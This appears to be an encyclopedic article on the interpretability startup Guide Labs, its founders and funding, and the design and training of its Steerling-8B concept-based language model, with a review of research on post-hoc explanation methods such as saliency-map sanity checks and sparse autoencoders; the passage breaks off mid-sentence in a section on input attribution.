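# Guide Labs and its founders Julius Adebayo and Fulton Wang

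## Guide Labs: founders, funding and products

Guide Labs is a San Francisco company that builds language models that trace their outputs to the inputs, concepts and training texts behind them. Julius Adebayo, a machine learning researcher, started the company in 2023 and is its chief executive. Its main product so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters (numbers set during training). The company also runs Clarity, a chat service that uses the same model.

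### What the company makes

A language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Steerling-8B has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. For each position in a passage, the program computes a long list of numbers, called the internal state, that summarizes the token there and its surroundings. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write this state as a vector h in the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Every token y in the vocabulary has its own vector, W_y, and the product h · W_y is that token's score, or logit. The program then turns the logits into probabilities, from which it picks a token. Most language models do this from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B instead fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens, but it computes logits from the internal state in the same way.

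Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Ordinary training doesn't require the numbers in h to correspond to anything a person would recognise, so an engineer can print them all and still not know why the model recommended one drug over another. In its March 2024 launch post (Y Combinator, *Guide Labs*, 2024), the company named medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields where experts want reasons as well as answers.

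The usual remedy is post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining a trained model that was not trained to be explainable. A researcher might fit a small classifier, called a probe, that predicts from the model's internal state whether a passage concerns medicine. If the probe works, the information is present in the state, but Madsen and colleagues point out that the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a more elaborate post-hoc tool, a second network that breaks a trained model's internal states into features. A feature can also help reconstruct those states without the model using it in its computation.

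Guide Labs' alternative is inherent interpretability, its term for building specified kinds of explanation into a model's data, architecture and training. Before training Steerling-8B, the company labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, meaning topics, tones and other ideas that a person can recognise. It then added a module to the model that splits the internal state, h, into concepts and a remainder. Each logit is a product with h, so the logit also splits into parts that add up to it exactly, and each concept's share can be read directly from the computation. Strengthening or weakening that share can change the output without retraining, which the company calls steering.

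The exactness here is arithmetical. It does not guarantee that a concept labeled "wildlife" responds to wildlife and nothing else, which only tests can determine.

### Who founded it

Adebayo is clearly a founder of Guide Labs. *Guide Labs*, the company's profile on the website of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, lists him as the only active founder. MIT News reports that he co-founded the company, and he signed its March 2026 essay, *Interpretable Intelligence*, as co-founder and chief executive. "Co-founder" implies at least one other founder, but accounts differ on who it was. Some name Fulton Wang, a researcher who has published with Adebayo. Press coverage in 2026 instead named Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, who led the design of Steerling-8B's architecture. *Guide Labs* (Chowdhry, 2025), a news report on the company's funding, mentioned only Adebayo.

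The sources closest to the company do not resolve this. The launch post of 27 March 2024 mentions "interpretability researchers and engineers" without naming them, and the Guide Labs team page names nobody either. Y Combinator lists only Adebayo under "active founders", which could mean that another founder has left or that Adebayo founded the company alone. Ismail is also missing from that profile, although she was plainly working at the company in 2026. If the press is right about her, the profile is incomplete and Wang's absence from it means little.

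Wang's publications don't settle whether Wang had a role at Guide Labs either. Wang's MIT thesis dates from 2018, five years before Y Combinator's founding date for the company. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, December 2023) gives Wang's affiliation as Meta. This doesn't rule out a role at Guide Labs, because the paper also lists Adebayo at another employer in the founding year: Prescient Design, part of the drug company Genentech. Guide Labs includes the paper in its team's previous work, but it could do so because of Adebayo's authorship alone.

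Wang is not among the nine people who signed the August 2026 technical report. Y Combinator also puts the team at nine, so the author list is probably close to the full staff. The list is evidence of who worked at Guide Labs in 2026, but much weaker evidence of who founded it in 2023, so Wang's role in founding the company remains unconfirmed. Wang and Adebayo certainly did research together.

### The three careers

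Adebayo earned master's degrees from MIT in 2015 and 2016 and a doctorate there in 2022. By the time of the 2023 paper, Adebayo was at Prescient Design. Much of Adebayo's research concerns explanations that mislead the people who rely on them. According to the technical report's credits, Adebayo supervised Guide Labs' Steerling project, designed and trained the program that labels text with concepts, and wrote the software package for the main training run.

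Wang's early work on interpretability used models simple enough for people to read. Wang's 2018 thesis under the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, *Addressing two issues in machine learning*, introduced the Falling Rule List, a classifier made of a chain of if-then rules. The predicted probability drops from each rule to the next, so the cases at greatest risk come first. Wang found that on real-world data a model could be made more interpretable without losing much accuracy, and Guide Labs would later make a similar argument about language models. The thesis also dealt with dataset shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. In *Thesis Summary*, a short account of this work, Wang described a broad interest in methods that give people insight into the world or into the methods' "own inner workings". The 2023 paper with Adebayo, to which the two contributed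 equally, addressed the related problem of how to group a model's mistakes by the training examples that influenced them.

Ismail's earlier work is the most direct precursor to Steerling-8B. She was first author of a 2024 paper, written with Adebayo and others, on concept bottleneck generative models, which route generation through labelled concepts and add a second, unlabelled channel for information the labels don't cover. A 2025 paper, also with Adebayo, applied concept bottlenecks to language models for protein design. At Guide Labs she led the design of the model architecture, the training recipe and the concept module. She also designed and ran the study of how interpretability changes as models grow, and worked with Andreas Madsen to devise the model's attention scheme, which determines which tokens can draw on which others.

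### Funding

Guide Labs joined Y Combinator's Winter 2024 batch, with Nicolas Dessaigne as its primary partner. Guide Labs' *Our Blog* dates the announcement of its seed round, a startup's first sizeable outside investment, to 17 November 2024. The company said it had closed the round at $9.3 million. Initialized Capital led the round, and Tectonic Ventures, Lombardstreet Ventures, Pioneer Fund, Y Combinator, E14 Fund and several individual investors took part.

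On 8 December 2025, Chowdhry reported that the company had raised $9 million in seed funding, again led by Initialized Capital. This is almost certainly the same $9.3 million, rounded down, since the report lists the same funds as the 2024 notice. The company's home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, also shows only those six firms. Guide Labs was presenting its first 8-billion-parameter model that week, which probably explains the report's timing. The report adds the names of some individual investors: Brett Gibson, Kulveer Taggar, Richard Aberman, JJ Fliegelman, Jonathan Frankle and Eric Norman.

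The round therefore closed no later than 17 November 2024, and it is the only one that Guide Labs has announced.

### From the first model to the technical report

In the launch post of March 2024 the company wrote that it had already developed interpretable foundation models, meaning large general-purpose ones. It presented one at the scale of eight billion parameters only in December 2025, in a run of four blog posts over a week:

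- Atlas (2 December), the system that labels training text with concepts.
- Causal diffusion language models (4 December), the type of model on which Steerling-8B rests.
- The 8-billion-parameter result itself (6 December).
- PRISM (8 December), a separate family of smaller models, from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, that show which patterns in the training data influenced a prediction.

On 23 February 2026, Guide Labs released the large model's weights (its trained parameters) and companion code, allowing outsiders to run it (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). This was a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Guide Labs billed it as the first inherently interpretable language model, a claim that needs a qualification about size. Madsen and colleagues themselves cite earlier designs, including the 2023 Backpack language models, which attach interpretable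 "sense vectors" to each token. They describe all of these predecessors as substantially smaller than Steerling, with far fewer concepts.

The February release lets users run the model but includes no code for training or fine-tuning it. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the downloadable package, describes it as inference-only. The package contains notebooks that attribute an output to concepts and to parts of the input. It does not directly support attribution to training data, one of the three abilities in the headline announcement, and the company asked anyone who wanted that feature to get in touch.

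Guide Labs releases the source code of Steerling-8B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but offers the weights "for research and evaluation purposes". The package page makes this distinction further down, while its table of model details just lists "Apache 2.0". The weights are treated differently because the training datasets, including Nemotron-CC-HQ and Dolmino Mix, came with varying terms, and some of the text was generated by other companies' models, which have terms of their own. Guide Labs was still reviewing what this means for users of the weights, and it directed questions about commercial use to an email address. A business therefore cannot assume that it may build a product on the model. Researchers can run it at home on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, since it needs about 18 gigabytes of memory.

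Two further releases narrowed these gaps. Guide Labs later released a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Ismail and Giang Nguyen led the release of both this version and the base model, according to the credits in the technical report. The company published that report in August 2026, after promising one in February. Madsen and colleagues use it to describe the training recipe, loss functions and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) in far more detail than the package page does. An outside group would still have to write its own training code from that description.

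### Clarity

Guide Labs opened its chat service on 3 June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). It runs on the instruction-following version of Steerling-8B and looks much like any other chatbot, with two additions.

One feature is a panel of explanations beside the conversation. When nothing is selected, it lists the most common concepts in the whole chat. The model writes in chunks, and a user who clicks on one sees the concepts that went into it. A second view shows the passages in the training set that most resemble the chunk. Madsen and colleagues say they retrieve similar passages, and do not claim to estimate which texts caused an output. This is a weaker claim than the one in Tim Fernholz's TechCrunch article on the model, quoted by MIT News, that every token can be traced to its origins in the training data.

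The other addition is a steering button. Plant and Guo asked Clarity about the fauna of Africa and got an answer about land animals. They then searched the list of concepts for "marine", chose "Marine Sea Life" and amplified it, and the new answer was about fish. A comparison panel showed the two answers side by side. They concede that rewording the prompt can often have the same effect, and they see more value in suppressing concepts, where prompts are less reliable. For example, when they asked for a description of a computer scientist, the result was heavily male. When they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral.

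They conclude from this that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One reworded paragraph is not enough evidence for that, since a description without gendered words is little indication of how a model would rank real applicants. The label is also broad and does not mention gender, so a user has to work out which concept to suppress.

When Clarity launched, it did not yet attribute outputs to parts of the prompt, but Plant and Guo promised to add this feature in the following months. The downloadable package had the feature but did not link outputs to training data. So in June 2026, neither product let the public try all three kinds of attribution on their own prompts.

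Plant and Guo invited companies to become partners and named no customers. Since then the company's blog has turned mostly to research and engineering, with a June post on editing models of single cells, an August post on scaling laws, and a 29 October post on running interpretable text-diffusion models. None of the autumn posts announces a new model, a new funding round or a customer.

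## Why the founders distrust explanations made after training

Adebayo's doubts about post-hoc explanations go back to his work on image classifiers at Google, five years before Guide Labs existed. He studied saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input said to matter most to a model's output. Researchers had many methods for drawing these maps and often chose among them by visual appeal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on how convincing a map looks.

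### The randomization tests

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and S(x) is the model's score for a class, the map is ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Other methods alter this calculation to get cleaner pictures. For example, Guided Backpropagation replaces negative gradients with zero as it works back through the network.

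The first test swaps a model's trained weights for random ones. The team started at the top layer, nearest the output, and worked down until no trained weights remained, redrawing the map at each stage. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by rank correlation between pixel scores and by measures of visual similarity.

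For the second test, they shuffled the training labels, then trained networks to fit more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing, and these networks did no better than guessing on new images. The team then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. They argued that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

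The first test follows similar logic. A trained network and a random one with the same architecture differ only in their weights, which hold everything the trained network has learned. If both produce the same map, the map carries no information about what training changed, though it may still reflect the architecture or the image. An edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a model, produced output strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird can easily mistake it for the reason the model answered "bird".

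Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which measures importance at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid, Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps did not change no matter how much of the network the team had destroyed.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The bird's shape remained visible after the team randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled, and the signed correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The scores depended on the trained weights, but a person looking at the picture could miss this.

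The multiplication by the image explains why. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w, while Integrated Gradients with a blank baseline gives a map proportional to w times x, pixel by pixel. If w is random, the gradient map is white noise, but the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

### Replies to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to a shorter version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Their reply, *A Note about* (2018), attributed the paper's finding to ignoring the signs of the scores and counting pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. When they corrected both, the maps of random and trained networks were uncorrelated. They agreed that how viewers read such maps needed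 more study. *Sanity Checks* answers much of their objection by reporting signed and unsigned results separately.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different problem with the choice of task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so sensible maps of a random network and a trained one might both highlight it, and they would match even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the right map was known and differed from what a random network would give. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group of classes. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its map for the trained network picked out the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both halves.

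Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the tests can also reward bad explanations. The usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between two maps, so a method that outputs random noise scores very well because its maps never resemble each other. A faithful method can score poorly because parts of its maps should stay the same. Suppose the lower layers compute φ(x) and the upper layers compute g(φ(x)). If φ doesn't depend on a patch of grass, neither does the network's output, whatever g is, so a good map should leave the grass blank both before and after g is randomized. Binder and colleagues also covered up parts of images and checked which maps best predicted the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat several gradient methods that do better on the randomization tests.

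These replies rule out using the tests to rank methods, and passing a test means little if noise can pass it. They also weaken the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, since Yona and Greenfeld found tasks where it is not. But the argument about φ only applies while some trained layers remain, so it doesn't explain why a map would persist when every layer is randomized, as Guided Backpropagation's did in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task might explain that. Both groups of critics accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues had presented the work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

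### Whether explanations help people find faults

In a later, more practical study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers: a misleading background, wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, and test images unlike the training data. For the first, they put every bird in the training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model sorted empty scenes of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

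Maps from the 15 methods tested did reveal that the model relied on the background. They put weight on it, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against one version of the correct answer. The methods were much worse at revealing wrong training labels. A mislabelled image got nearly the same map whether the model had trained on the right label or the wrong one.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With three kinds of saliency map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. But the latter's ratings were spread out, and some people still recommended it. Participants rejected models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

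The researchers in that study knew what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where the user doesn't know, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed only if adding one of these signals to an image switched the model's answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

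They tested three types of explanation: saliency maps, rankings of influential training examples, and TCAV, which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes, saliency maps and TCAV could both detect them. The blur was much harder to detect. Saliency maps also highlighted the tag even in models that did not use it.

A user study compared 200 participants, some of whom had been warned of possible spurious signals and some of whom had not. The table gives each group's median willingness to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

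| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (saliency map) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, each explanation still lowered the median rating for the flawed model from 4 (approval) to 3 (indecision), a statistically significant change, but indecision would not stop a hospital from deploying the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the study more optimistically. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown signals, and according to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective on them.

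### Wang's work on readable models and model errors

Wang's research started with models that need no separate explanation. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2015) complained that typical machine learning models are very complicated and that the methods behind them were never meant to let people reason about individual predictions. They proposed the falling rule list instead. In one they built from mammography data, the first rule covers patients aged 60 or over with an irregularly shaped mass, whose risk of malignancy is 85%. The second covers remaining patients aged 45 or over whose mass has a spiculated (spiky) margin, and their risk is 78%. Patients who match none of the six rules have a 10% risk.

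To build a list, the algorithm first collects combinations of features that occur often in the data, then searches for a good selection and order. To keep the rules in falling order of risk, the model gives patients who match no rule baseline odds, then multiplies the odds by at least 1 at each rule moving up the list. A doctor can check any prediction by reading down the list, because the list is the whole model.

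*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang's 2023 paper with Adebayo, takes the opposite approach. It starts with a finished model and looks for groups of mistakes that share a cause. A hip-fracture model might fail on one group of X-rays because it learned to recognize the first hospital's scanner, and on another because it had never seen patients of that kind. Wang and colleagues define the cause of a prediction by its training data. They estimate how much the model's loss (its error score) on a test example z would change if one removed a training example z′ and retrained:

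I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the loss curves around the parameters' final values. A vector listing every training example's influence on a test example would be enormous. The method instead computes a short vector for each example, so that the product of two vectors approximates the influence of one example on the other. It then groups test examples whose vectors are close together. Wang and colleagues proved that examples with similar short vectors have similar influences. Their method beat earlier ones on two benchmarks.

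This is a post-hoc method, which Adebayo helped develop after publishing the studies above. In 2015, Wang objected to models that people can't reason about, which is different from saying that explanations of such models are unreliable. Neither paper supports attributing Guide Labs' broader position to Wang.

### The company's argument

Adebayo put that position most bluntly in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay on the Guide Labs website that likens post-hoc interpretability to "reading tea leaves". It shows the output of 15 attribution methods on an image model whose last layer is random. The pictures still look plausible, and Adebayo concludes that if an explanation doesn't distinguish a trained model from a broken one, it isn't explaining the model. But Binder and colleagues criticized this version of the test most directly. With only the last layer random, every other layer still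 responds to the same parts of the image, so even a perfect attribution map should keep some of its structure.

The technical report makes a more careful case. Madsen and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for good predictions. That training doesn't encourage the model's internal state to split into parts a person would recognize, or teach the model to respond meaningfully when a word is missing. Post-hoc methods assume such structure exists and try to recover it.

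Probes are their clearest example, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomized representations. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in the input, but a user usually wants to know what would happen if a word were removed. Deleting the word tests that more directly, but an ordinary model may never have been trained on text with missing words, so the change in its output could be an artefact of the unusual input.

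Their last argument is that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. Two training runs may produce models that perform the same but work differently inside, so the explanation depends on which model is produced. This objection is weaker than the others, because faithful explanations of models that work differently should differ, and someone auditing a bank's lending model needs to know how that particular model works. Guide Labs responds by fixing the list of concepts and the way of computing their contributions before training. This makes two models easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that they would give the same concept the same weight.

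### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues turn these complaints into a definition. A model is inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the things named in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts what will happen when someone changes those things. If it predicts that a logit will fall by a certain amount, the actual change must match within a tolerance, ξ.
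3. **Validity:** the changes used to check the explanation are of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.
4. **Interpretation:** the human-readable descriptions are accurate.
5. **Coverage:** the named parts account for at least a set share of the prediction, ζ, and the explanation reports what is left over.

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern what people can learn from it. A model can meet the first three and fail the last two. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation could predict exactly what happens when someone suppresses the concept, but its label would mislead them into thinking they had suppressed only information about sports.

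The definition leaves ξ and ζ open, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on how strict one chooses to be. It covers only the specified kinds of attribution, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that every part of such a model is understandable. The definition also allows for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, instead of building the model this way from the start, though Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from fine-tuning.

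### How post-hoc methods do in practice

A method without a guarantee may still work. Madsen and colleagues concede that each post-hoc approach "can in principle succeed". In particular, one can test whether an explanation agrees with a finished model by using it to predict the effect of a change, making the change, and comparing the result with the prediction. An explanation that keeps passing this test is useful even if nobody trained the model to support it. Adebayo's own studies include practical successes, such as the maps that exposed the sky and bamboo backgrounds.

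The strongest recent evidence for the company's view concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a trained model's internal states into features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, to check which ones they found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

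They then applied the idea of the 2018 tests to real language models, comparing trained autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values. The main scores were close: the partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained ones on how well another model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting given concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. An edit might change the model's output about which country Paris is in without changing its output about the language spoken there.

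In his essay, Adebayo summarizes this as random baselines matching trained autoencoders, which is too strong. The closest match came from a "soft-frozen" version, whose feature directions start random but can move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. Training can therefore account for up to 36% of each direction's squared length, and the part of the network that decides when a feature is active trains freely. Fully frozen directions did worse on most measures. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variation, against 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the trained one. On editing facts they scored 0.57 to 0.62, while the trained version reached about 0.72 to 0.74. They sometimes matched the trained version, but only on detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers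 evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Sparse autoencoders have also found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that Madsen and colleagues themselves call striking, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety. Finding such a feature doesn't prove that the model computes with it, but the editing scores show that changing features can alter a model's answers in a fairly targeted way. Partly random directions work about as well. That may not matter to someone who only wants to make the edit, but it should matter to someone who wants to know why the model gave its original answer, because many different sets of directions could pass the same test.

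Post-hoc methods are also the only ones available for most existing language models, because their developers did not train them to meet Guide Labs' conditions. Building explanations into a model reduces the need for testing but does not eliminate it, because someone still has to check that the concept labels are accurate, as with the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

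## How Steerling-8B is built to explain its outputs

The concept labels on Steerling-8B's training text come from Atlas, a pipeline that itself relies on other language models.

### Labelling the training text

In *Atlas*, Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) started with a sample of 6.6 million documents, roughly a million from each of six categories such as web pages, code and scientific writing. They split these into 44 million chunks, joining sentences until each chunk reached about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. They used chunks because a model asked to label a long document tends to give a coarse summary.

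One chunk, from a text on how moons wobble, mentions "icy satellites such as Io and possibly Titan". A language model from the company Mistral read each chunk and attached short free-form tags. For this one they included "icy-satellites", "tidal-dissipation" and "celestial-bodies". The whole sample yielded about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The team then turned tags into concepts:

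1. An embedding model converted each tag into 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Monson and colleagues give "icy satellites", "frozen planet" and "interstellar ice diffusion" as tags that belong together.
2. The Mistral model scored how well the tags in each group fitted together. The team dropped 17,443 groups and kept 62,557.
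3. The same model read 50 to 100 tags from each group, then wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
4. The team merged groups with nearly identical names and descriptions, in two or three rounds, which left about 33,600 concepts.

The tag "icy-satellites" ended up under "Planetary moons", which Atlas describes as natural satellites with icy compositions. The name is broader than the description, since it covers Earth's Moon, which isn't icy. Such mismatches matter because Clarity lists concepts by name. A language model can also give a plausible name to a meaningless group, so Guide Labs later had people check a sample.

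The team also added fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment, bringing the total to 33,732 labels. To label the whole corpus, Adebayo trained a smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the sampled chunks, chosen to include enough examples of rare concepts. The annotator turns a chunk into 1,024 numbers and compares them with a similar list for each content concept. Guide Labs ran it on about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. It could label a chunk about Jupiter's moon Europa "Planetary moons" even if the Mistral model had never processed that chunk.

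About 38% of the concepts belong to science. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of the training corpus. But the sample gave each category similar weight, even though filtered web text and rewritten versions of it made up about 84% of the tokens in the main training run. The share of science therefore partly reflects how the team sampled, and the list may divide physics more finely than everyday subjects.

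Outsiders can inspect the output of a later version of the pipeline. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) released 95 million labelled chunks of educational web text. The labels come from a list of 16,790 concepts that differs from Steerling-8B's, so checking them provides only indirect evidence about that model's labels.

### Filling in blanks

Steerling-8B learns by predicting hidden tokens in text. The training program picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask token with probability t. The loss is the average of −log p over the hidden positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

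To generate text, the program starts with a block of 64 masked tokens. The model predicts every masked token in the block, the program keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and the model runs again with that token in place. When the block is full, the program starts the next one. Madsen and colleagues used this procedure for benchmarks. It still fixes one token at a time, but it can fill a block in any order. Each prediction can use tokens before and after it in the same block, as well as tokens in earlier blocks, but not those in later blocks. Finished blocks no longer change, so the program can store their intermediate results and reuse them.

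In *Causal Diffusion Language Models*, Ismail and Adebayo (2025) prefer filling in blanks to writing from left to right. They argue that a model which commits to one next token at a time is poorly suited to controlling concepts such as politeness, regret and sarcasm, which usually spread over a phrase. A model that fills in blanks can express a concept anywhere in the block. The mask also gives it a trained representation of a missing word, which helps measure how much each word in a prompt matters. The post's byline calls Ismail "Co-Founder & CSO", so the company itself, as well as the press, has named her as a founder.

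The argument about phrases isn't decisive, because researchers had already steered left-to-right models by adding directions to their internal states, and Guide Labs has trained left-to-right models with its own concept module. The mask is a better reason, because ordinary next-token training never includes blanks. The choice also had a drawback. When Ismail and Adebayo compared models with 1.5 billion parameters, the left-to-right model was the most accurate for a given amount of training text.

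### The concept module

In an ordinary model the internal state, h, goes straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first passes it through the concept module. A small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each known concept, meaning each concept on the Atlas list. Every concept also has a learned direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, the same length as h. The module multiplies each direction Kᵢ by its activation kᵢ and adds the results:

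k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

Another network does the same for about 101,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels in advance, and produces û. The residual, ε, is whatever remains:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives the sum of all three, so the logit for a token y also has three parts:

logit = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

This sum is exact by definition, for any model and any set of concepts. If someone attached random concept directions to a finished model and defined the residual the same way, the parts would still add up. Exactness therefore can't distinguish a trained module from a random one. Adebayo's 2018 tests checked whether saliency maps could make that kind of distinction. Because the sum is exact, the output layer also gets the same h as it would without the module, unless someone steers the model. How well the sum explains an output depends on how small the residual is and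 whether the concept labels are right.

An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), was stricter. It passed only the known and unknown parts to the output layer, so anything the concepts missed was lost. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller model, but performance dropped so much that they kept it.

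Suppose that, for the token "moon", the known concepts contribute +5, the unknown concepts −4 and the residual +1. The logit is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. Madsen and colleagues summarize such sums with a measure called concept contribution, which uses absolute sizes:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|) = (5 + 4) / (5 + 4 + 1) = 9/10

Yet removing the residual would halve the logit, from 2 to 1, because the known and unknown parts mostly cancel. The measure also combines those two parts. Contributions of +0.5 from known concepts, +8.5 from unknown concepts and +1 from the residual would give 9/10 too, even though most of the prediction would come from concepts that nobody had labelled before training.

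### Training the concepts to match their labels

The arithmetic alone doesn't tie the "Planetary moons" direction to moons or keep the residual small. Guide Labs trains the whole model on a weighted sum of four losses to encourage both:

- The language modelling loss penalizes wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss penalizes differences between the known concepts' activations and the Atlas labels.
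- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between û and what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts. Reducing it pushes the residual towards zero.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts, to keep the unknown concepts from duplicating the labelled ones. It only measures linear relationships.

The concept loss uses labels that apply to a whole chunk rather than to particular words. If kₜ is a concept's activation at masked token t, the model's probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk is 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ). For example, activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens, and zero elsewhere, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. One strong activation is enough to make this probability high, so the model has to learn which words in a chunk about Titan concern moons.

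The loss treats any concept missing from a chunk's list as absent. But the annotator learned from lists of concepts that were present, with no confirmed absences. If the annotator misses a concept that is present, training penalizes the model for detecting that concept.

Early in training, the networks that compute the activations are unreliable, so the program replaces the known part with one built from the correct Atlas labels, and the unknown part with the exact remainder of h. This lets the output layer learn from accurate inputs. It also limits leakage, such as the hidden information about gender in the "sports" concept, because the language modelling loss can't add information to the replaced activations.

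For known concepts, the program makes this replacement every time at first and half the time by the end of the main run. The rate then falls to zero during mid-training, a shorter stage on another 150 billion tokens. The model has to work without correct labels because none are available when someone uses it, but ending the replacement also removes a protection against leakage.

Residual dropout discourages the model from relying on the residual by randomly blanking it out during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training. Because information stored in the residual is sometimes missing, the model does better if it stores that information in concepts. From mid-training on, the module also uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token. This makes explanations shorter, but whatever the weaker concepts would have contributed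 now goes into the residual.

Changing a concept's activation while holding the rest fixed changes the logit, so concepts have a causal effect in the final step. This partly answers a worry raised in a forum post on GreaterWrong, that training on labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. But the layers before the module could still determine an answer in ways the labels don't capture, then activate whichever concepts make the words of that answer more likely.

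### Three kinds of attribution

Input attribution measures how much each word in the prompt affected the output. Madsen and colleagues define it as the logit with the word present minus the logit with a mask in its place. In practice they estimate it with Integrated Gradients, which Adebayo tested on images in 2018, using the mask in place of a blank image. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, T, and the path from the mask's list to the word's list has S steps:

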